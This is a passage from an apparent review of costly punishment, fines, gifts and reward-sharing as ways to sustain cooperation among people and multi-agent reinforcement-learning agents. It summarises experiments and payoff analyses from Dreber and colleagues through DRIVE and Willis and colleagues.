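The studies by Perolat, Hughes, Köster, Dasgupta, Tang and their respective colleagues did not show retaliation among learning agents, and some of their designs leave little room for it. Perolat and colleagues' agents had no memory and all looked alike to each other, so an agent returning from a time-out could not identify the agent that had hit it. Tang and colleagues' detector learns only from the game's own reward, before punishment is applied. It therefore never counts a fine as harm, and the rule never punishes an agent for punishing. If the detector learned from reward after punishment instead, it might classify fining as defection, and two agents could then keep fining each other.

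Mohamed and colleagues' inequity-averse agents sometimes fined one another until the group's return was far below zero. Envy is enough to explain this, although it looks like retaliation, because an agent that has fallen behind gains by fining anyone ahead of it, regardless of who fined whom first.

### Whether winners punish

In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) studied how punishing affects the punisher. They had 104 students in the Boston area play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.75, and when it ended, the computer matched the players with new partners.

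In each round, a player could cooperate, which cost 1 unit and gave the partner 2 or 3, depending on the session. Defecting took 1 unit from the partner and gave it to the defector. In half the sessions, players could instead punish, which cost 1 unit and took 4 from the partner.

| | Partner gains 2 | Partner gains 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without the option to punish | 21.2% | 43.0% |
| Cooperation with the option to punish | 52.4% | 59.7% |
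| Punishment, as a share of decisions | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Punishment raised cooperation substantially, but average payoffs did not change significantly. The losses from punishing roughly offset the gains from extra cooperation.

Players who punished more earned less. In the sessions where cooperation was worth 2 units, the five highest earners never punished. They may have met fewer defectors, so Dreber and colleagues looked at how players reacted when a partner defected. High earners usually defected in return, while low earners were more likely to punish. Punishment rarely restored cooperation and sometimes provoked retaliation. In one six-round game, a player answered a defection with three punishments in a row, the partner punished back four times, and they finished with −20 and −14 units.

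*When Punishment Pays* (2013) objects that this game differs from most studies of punishment in two ways. First, players punish instead of cooperating or defecting, whereas in a public goods game they decide separately, after contributing or not, whether to punish. Second, a player in a pair can already retaliate against a defector by defecting, so punishment adds little. In a larger group, withholding a contribution also hurts the cooperators, and punishment is the only way to single out the free-rider.

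The objection limits how far the result applies but does not overturn it. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) also studied pairs, but made some players stronger than others. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated. Punishment brought no further benefit, and under some conditions it made the target more likely to defect and retaliate. Like these experiments, the two-agent Coin Game has no third player, but Tang and colleagues' agents cannot retaliate against a fine, and punishment worked there.

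### Whether the gains come later

Most of these experiments lasted about ten rounds. Gächter, Renner and Sefton suspected that this was why punishment had seemed to cost more than it was worth, and they published a longer experiment in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008).

Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* describes an experiment in which fixed groups played for 50 rounds. Players who could punish earned considerably more than players in an equally long game without punishment. Players also contributed more and needed to punish less. Gächter's explanation was that free-riders knew the group included punishers, so the threat was usually enough.

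Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports that earnings fell steeply in the fiftieth and last round, when players either tried to free-ride or punished others who could no longer respond. Gächter argued that real relationships seldom have such a definite end.

The experiment gave players one anonymous chance to punish in each round, so they could not take revenge on a known punisher. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested whether the long-run gain survives when players can take revenge. In Melbourne, 120 students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four, with ten groups in each of three versions. The first version had no punishment. The second allowed a single anonymous round of punishment after each contribution, with player labels that changed every time. In the third, labels stayed the same, everyone saw who had punished whom, and players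 could keep punishing until nobody was willing or able to continue.

The table gives averages per player per round for the second half of the game. The losses are the difference between what players earned and what they would have earned from their contributions alone.

| Rounds 16 to 30 | Contribution | Earnings | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.5 | 22.7 | 0 |
| One anonymous chance to punish | 14.8 | 27.7 | 1.2 |
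| Open punishment with retaliation | 12.5 | 24.3 | 3.2 |

Groups with anonymous punishment earned significantly more than groups without punishment, which confirms the earlier result in a shorter game. With open punishment, contributions were nearly as high, but earnings were not significantly better than with no punishment. Some players under open punishment kept feuding, so spending on punishment did not decline. With ten groups per version, the difference in earnings between the two kinds of punishment was not significant either, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much retaliation reduces the gain from punishment.

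Gächter and colleagues' argument depends on punishment becoming rare, which a longer game does not guarantee. Learning agents usually play far more rounds than people do. Tang and colleagues' agents punished less as defection declined, but the agents that learned to punish every action never stopped doing so, despite a long training run.

A long game may even make early punishment more harmful if players need their earnings to contribute later. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) studied groups whose earnings carried over from one round to the next. Heavy early punishment often led to retaliation, and these groups did poorly in the long term. Harvest lacks this particular danger, because the points agents lose to fines do not affect how fast apples grow back.

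## Redistribution that moves reward without destroying it

Each costly punishment reduces a group's total reward by c + δ, which the group has to earn back before it gains anything. The group would avoid this loss if the reward an offender gave up went to another agent. Some researchers have therefore let agents collect fines from each other, and others have let them give each other gifts. If one agent receives exactly what another gives up, the transfer is zero-sum, and the group's total changes only if agents behave differently as a result.

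### When the punisher keeps the fine

In the five-player public goods game from earlier, each punishment cost both the punisher and the target 0.7. Suppose instead that the 0.7 moves from the target to the punisher, who pays no fee. The four other players can still take 2.8 from a free-rider, so contributing pays better under the same condition as before:

2.8(qD − qC) > 0.4,

where qD and qC are now the probabilities that a player fines a free-rider and a contributor. What a player collects from others is the same whether or not it contributes, so this income drops out of the comparison, as the cost of punishing did. The deterrent is as strong as before, and fining a contributor by mistake no longer reduces the group's total.

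| Who gets fined | Gain from free-riding, after fines | Group's total if all contribute | The same total if punishment destroys reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.4 | 15 | 15 |
| Free-riders only | −2.4 | 15 | 15 |
| Everybody | 0.4 | 15 | −13 |

The transfer also removes the second-order problem, because a player that fines a free-rider gains 0.7. But it gains the same 0.7 by fining a contributor, so a learner that cares only about its own reward will fine all four others in every round, whatever they did, and collect 2.8. If all five players do this, each collects 2.8 and loses 2.8. Selectivity is then zero, free-riding is again better by 0.4, and the group ends up with 5 points, the same as with a costly punishment that nobody was willing to use.

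Fines paid to the punisher therefore need a restriction that makes fining defectors more profitable than fining cooperators. In the berry game, the restriction is that punishers can collect only from marked agents.

### A penalty that has to match the action

*Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) restricts penalties without requiring anyone to define an offence. In each round, an agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and may also name one of these actions to penalise. If its partner took the named action, a fixed penalty |p| moves from the partner's reward to the agent's. Otherwise no reward moves. An agent cannot name both actions, so it gains from a penalty only when it predicts its partner's action correctly.

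The first experiment tested pairs of independent Q-learners with no memory of earlier rounds. The agents started by choosing at random and explored less and less over 4,000 rounds. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator loses 0.5. With the penalty, pairs settled on full cooperation after about 500 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. Without it, some pairs ended in mutual defection.

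Penalties also brought rewards close to the maximum in Chicken. In the Stag Hunt, plain learners already did nearly as well as possible. Of the values tried, from −5 to 10, a p of −2 gave the best results across the three games. (With a positive p, the target gains reward, and some of these values led to little or no cooperation.)

Schmid and colleagues then used a public goods game with 32, 64 or 128 agents, paired at random each round. Each agent could penalise only its current partner. With penalties, cooperation rose above 90% at every group size, but it stayed low and unstable without them. The penalties were much larger here, from 20 to 300 points, and higher penalties worked better.

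These numbers look very large next to a contribution of 1 point, but the payoffs in the experiments were probably larger too. Under the published formula, 32 agents can earn a total of at most 32 points per round, yet the plot of their total reward runs up to 1,000. The results for 64 and 128 agents are also roughly as large as they would be if every payoff were multiplied by the number of agents.

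### Why some agents penalise cooperators

Full cooperation is not an equilibrium of the two-player game. Suppose both agents cooperate and name defection, so that each gets 1. If one names cooperation instead, it gets 3 and its partner gets −1. The partner can then avoid the penalty by defecting, which makes naming defection profitable again. In the only equilibrium of a single round, agents randomize, cooperating half the time and naming defection 62.5% of the time.

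Schmid and colleagues found similar cycles when they analysed how strategies would spread in a population. They suggest that their learners nevertheless settled on cooperation because they explored less over time. If so, agents that continued to explore might not have kept cooperating.

The larger groups never fully settled on penalising defectors. With 64 agents and a penalty of 160, about 50 agents ended up cooperating and naming defection, about ten cooperated but named cooperation, and about four defected and named cooperation. Few defectors were left to penalise, but penalties on cooperators continued at a steady rate.

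As a rough estimate from these counts, a cooperator met one of the 14 agents that named cooperation in about 22% of rounds and lost an average of about 36 points per round to them. A defector met an agent that named defection in about 79% of rounds and lost about 127 points per round. Selectivity was therefore clearly positive, at about 0.57. But each agent that named cooperation collected about 150 points per round, almost all of it from cooperators. Destructive punishment would have wasted this reward, whereas the transfer concentrated it among a minority of agents. The study reports total reward and cooperation, neither of which measures this inequality.

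Agents had a reason to use the penalty. Schmid and colleagues varied how many agents in a group of 16 could penalise others. Late in training, agents with this ability earned more than those without it, however many of each there were. As the number of penalisers rose from eight to 12, each additional one lowered the others' returns, but the group did best when all 16 could penalise.

### Fines in larger and changing games

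Tang and colleagues tested Schmid and colleagues' method as LPOLA, whose agents pursued penalties and scored below plain learners in three of four spatial games. It is unclear whether that version was still zero-sum, because Tang and colleagues call the punisher's gain a "pseudo-reward" and do not say whether it is deducted from the target's reward. If the simulation supplied the gain, agents received more total reward than the game produced. The comparison counts only reward from the games, however, so the low scores mean that the agents cleared less snow or caught fewer stags. A zero-sum transfer does not protect a group from this loss, because agents that concentrate on collecting penalties produce less to share.

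A fixed penalty also has to suit the size of the payoffs. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains 0.5, which a penalty of 2 can outweigh. If every payoff were ten times as large, defecting would gain 5, and the same penalty could no longer deter it.

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, avoid this problem by basing the transfer on the difference between agents' rewards. Their method, called DRIVE, works in three steps:

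1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it calculated.

If the neighbour has been doing worse than the sender, the difference is negative, so reward moves from the sender to the neighbour. For example, suppose that two cooperators get −1 each, two defectors get −2 each, a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. A cooperator whose partner keeps exploiting it has an average of −3. The defector reports 0, receives a reply of −3 and ends up with −3, while the cooperator ends up with 0. The transfer swaps their payoffs:

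| Payoff after the transfer | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | 0 |
| Defect | −3 | −2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does, and this remains true if all the payoffs become larger or smaller in proportion.

With two agents, one gains what the other loses, but in larger groups DRIVE's formula can raise or lower the total reward that agents learn from. Suppose one agent earns 4, its two neighbours each earn 1 and have an average reward of 1, and only the top earner sends its reward. It loses 3, but each neighbour gains 3, so the total rises from 6 to 9. If two agents earn 4 and one earns 1, the high earners lose 3 each and the third agent gains only 3, so the total falls from 9 to 6.

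Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coin Games with two and four agents, and a twelve-agent Harvest, with 20 runs of each. When the payoffs stayed fixed, DRIVE agents were among the most cooperative in every game. MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, did slightly better in Harvest.

The researchers then made the payoffs grow, shrink, jump or fluctuate during training. DRIVE's agents kept cooperating, apart from short dips when the payoffs came close to zero. MATE's agents became much less cooperative in nearly every case.

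DRIVE relies on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could send a false difference and so impose an unjustified penalty on a neighbour. Even with honest reports, it penalises agents for earning more than their neighbours, regardless of how they did it, which leaves it open to the same objection as envious fining.

### Gifts

*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) gave agents an extra action that rewards another agent, and found that gifting could greatly improve learning in a game about a shared resource.

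Whether a gift changes the group's total reward depends on where the gift comes from. Under a zero-sum rule, the giver loses what the recipient gains, leaving the total unchanged. If agents have a separate budget only for gifts, each gift adds new reward to the game. A fixed budget limits how much reward gifts can add in an episode, whereas a budget that refills as an agent earns reward lets successful agents give more.

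Zero-sum gifts have a basic weakness, which Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove for games that agents play once. Each of N agents can give away an amount gᵢ, which the others share equally. An agent's reward then changes by

−gᵢ + (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ gⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other agents. Whatever the others do, an agent that gives nothing keeps gᵢ more than one that gives. Nobody gives anything in equilibrium, and adding gifts to a game leaves its equilibria in pure strategies unchanged.

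Gifts of this kind therefore cannot make cooperation an equilibrium in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They may still make agents more likely to reach a cooperative equilibrium in a game that already has one. The Stag Hunt has one because only fear keeps its players from cooperating.

In Wang and colleagues' Stag Hunt, two agents that hunt together get 2 points each, and an agent that forages always gets 1. An agent that hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10 points, depending on the version. Agents could give 10 points or nothing. The table shows how often a pair of Q-learners with neural networks ended up hunting together over 1,024 runs of each version. The second column follows from the payoffs.

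| Loss from hunting alone | Hunting pays if the partner hunts more than | Both hunt, without gifts | Both hunt, with gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% of the time | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| 6 | 87.5% of the time | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| 10 | 91.7% of the time | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifting helped when hunting was risky and hurt slightly when it was not, perhaps because the extra actions made exploration harder. Even at its best, gifting left about four in five pairs foraging. It helped less in larger groups. With a loss of 6, the share of successful runs rose from 7.8% to 12.1% with three agents, and from 5.1% to 7.4% with four.

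Wang and colleagues think that gifts early in training make hunting less risky. This cannot be the whole explanation for the one-shot games, because agents choose their gifts and actions at the same time. A gift arrives whether its recipient hunts or forages, so it does not change which action earns more. The benefit must come from how the agents learn. Perhaps giving away 10 points reduces an agent's reward so much that any action without a gift looks good by comparison. An agent that often happened to hunt early on would then learn to hunt more.

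### Learning whom to reward

A gift is more useful if it depends on what the recipient does. An independent learner has trouble discovering this because it gets no more credit for changing another agent's behaviour with gifts than with punishment.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, built agents that do take account of how others learn. Each agent has one neural network for its own actions and another that decides how much to reward each of the others. Training repeats four steps:

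1. The agents play an episode and reward each other.
2. Each agent updates its policy, using the reward from the game plus the incentives it received.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent works out how its incentives changed the others' policies, and how those changes affected its own reward from the game. It then adjusts its incentives to increase that reward.

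The fourth step requires a model of how the others learn. In the basic version, agents have direct access to each other's networks. A version in which agents estimate the others' policies from behaviour also worked, but they learned more slowly.

Yang and colleagues first used the game Escape Room. In the two-agent version, one agent has to pull a lever, losing 1 point of reward, so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Agents with learned incentives came close to the best possible total of 9. Plain learners never found a cooperative solution. Learners with an ordinary action for giving reward sometimes did, but their results varied greatly across the 20 runs.

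Fining had brought no benefit in the original Cleanup, but this method worked in smaller, two-agent versions of the game. One agent learned to clean the river, while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Over five runs, these pairs collected far more apples than plain learners or agents with guilt, and came close to the result of a central controller trained on the total reward.

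A reward given when an agent clears waste makes that specific action more attractive, whereas a free-rider can avoid a fine by standing idle. For much of training, the harvester gave noticeably more reward to an agent that cleared waste than to one that fired its cleaning beam and missed.

### Who pays for the incentives

Yang and colleagues' incentives are not zero-sum. An agent adjusts its incentives to maximise

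(its own reward from the game) − α × (total incentives given),

but the network that chooses its actions never pays for them. The weight α was 1 in Escape Room, 0.0001 in Cleanup and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Cleanup, a harvester could give the cleaner as much as 2 points in a step, worth two apples, while counting this as a cost of only 0.0002. In effect, the simulation supplied the reward.

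Yang and colleagues argue that only the part of the agent that decides on incentives should bear their cost. They keep α, the weight on that cost, small because the cost applies from the start, while the benefit appears only after the recipient has learned. A large α therefore drives the incentives to zero too soon. Without any cost, agents may give rewards that serve no purpose.

The reported Cleanup scores count apples and exclude incentives, so the higher scores reflect a larger harvest. But the experiment does not show that a harvester would give up its own apples to reward a cleaner. Escape Room is better evidence that agents will give up their own reward, since α was 1 there, although the agents learned more slowly from the cost than from the benefit. It is also an easy case, because giving slightly more than 1 point brings in 10.

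Free incentives can also support exploitation. When Yang and colleagues paired one of their agents with a plain learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, their agent rewarded its partner for cooperating while defecting itself. The pair's total reward per round was close to −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that incentives alter the game when they do not come from the giver's own reward. In the paper's method, an agent gives away part of the reward it earns and keeps the rest, so the total reward stays constant.

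Each agent gives more to those who helped it more, up to 1/(N − 1) of its own reward to each. To measure how much another agent helped, the giver estimates its future reward given what that agent did and compares this with the average over what that agent might have done. An agent that made things worse receives nothing, which offers the giver some protection against exploitation.

In a theoretical analysis of two-player games, Kong and colleagues found that such agents always cooperate in the Stag Hunt and cooperate more than half the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This result does not contradict Wang and colleagues' proof, because a built-in rule sets the gifts, so agents cannot choose to keep everything.

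### Agreeing to share before the game

Agents could also agree beforehand to share what they earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate the smallest share that players must give up for cooperation to become the best choice whatever the others do. In the simplest version, each of n players keeps a proportion s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Player i ends up with

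s rᵢ + ((1 − s)/(n − 1)) Σⱼ rⱼ,

where the sum again runs over the other players.

In the five-player public goods game, contributing costs a player 0.4 and gives each of the other four 0.6. Under the agreement, the player bears only 0.4s of the cost and gets back a share of the others' gains, worth 0.6(1 − s). Contributing pays better if

0.6(1 − s) > 0.4s,

which means that s must be below 0.6. Each player has to hand over slightly more than 40% of its reward. When everybody contributes, each earns 3, passes on about 1.2 and receives about 1.2, so the agreement costs nobody anything.

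Larger groups may need to share almost all their reward to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 unit of reward and gives the others 3 in total, divided equally. Two players can then each keep up to 75% of their reward, but ten can keep only 25% and 100 can keep less than 3%. As the group grows, each player gains less from any one player's cooperation and so has less reason to give up reward for it.

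If each player's cooperation benefits just one neighbour, every player needs to share only with the neighbour whose cooperation it depends on, and can keep 75% of its reward however large the group is. Willis and colleagues suggest that in many games, players may need to share with only a few others.

The agreement has to be binding, because a player gains by keeping its own reward while the others still share theirs. Some players may also refuse to join. In Chicken, for example, a player that expects its opponent to give way has no reason to share. The calculation also needs a complete table of payoffs, which would contain about 30 billion numbers for 30 players, so it is impractical for a world like Harvest.

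Learning agents may do badly even when sharing rewards gives them the right incentives, as the groups of seven in Commons Harvest did. In Tang and colleagues' stag hunt, agents trained with the reward-mixing method D3C left the game after hunting and got no share of later catches, so they learned to wait until the last few steps to hunt. As a result, they probably often missed the chance to hunt together.

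### Paying for cooperation or threatening defectors

An agreement to share lasts the whole game, but a gift has to be repeated. In the public goods game, a free-rider gives up 0.4 by contributing, so another player has to give it at least 0.4 every round. The giver gets 0.6 from each contribution, which leaves it a gain of at most 0.2. A punisher gives up nothing while the other players obey its threat. The lone punisher in the earlier example lost 2.1 in total by punishing a free-rider three times, then gained 0.6 per round once the free-rider contributed.

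| Rounds of cooperation | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer's net gain | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Punisher's net gain | −1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 27.9 |

A player that expects more than five rounds of cooperation would rather punish than give, although the group as a whole earns more with gifts. Each contribution adds 2 points to the group's total in both cases, but the three punishments destroy 4.2 points, which leaves the group permanently behind one that used gifts. This comparison favours punishment in one respect, because it assumes that the free-rider never needs to be punished again.

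Gifts also have a second-order problem. The three players that neither give nor punish each gain 0.6 per round from the new contribution, three times as much as the giver. The reward spent on gifts grows with the number of players who need them to cooperate, while the reward spent on punishment grows with the number who defect.

Learning agents sometimes keep cooperating after the rewards for it become too small to justify it. In a version of Escape Room where only one agent could give rewards, the other kept pulling the lever even when the reward it received no longer made up for the penalty, because by then it was exploring so little that it rarely tried anything else. The giver could therefore give less, but only while the recipient rarely explored. An agent that continued to explore would eventually discover that staying put earned it more.

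Agents that reward others can also forget which actions to reward. Late in training in Cleanup, the harvester began to reward shots that missed the waste. Yang and colleagues think it had forgotten the difference between hits and misses because its partner no longer missed. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected a similar problem with punishment when their classifiers no longer encountered free-riders.

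The table compares the three ways in which one agent can change another's reward.

| | Reward destroyed | Who has reason to act | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly punishment | c + δ each time | Agents with an added motive, such as envy or a bonus, or a private benefit from the target's reform | Nobody punishes, or punishers hit cooperators and the losses exceed the gains |
| Fines paid to the punisher | None, if the punisher receives all that the target pays | Any agent that can collect, whether from defectors or cooperators | Agents fine cooperators too, or pursue fines and neglect the task |
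| Gifts | None, if the giver pays the full amount | Agents that gain more from another's cooperation than they pay for it, and can learn that they do | Agents keep their reward or leave the paying to others, and recipients go back to defecting |
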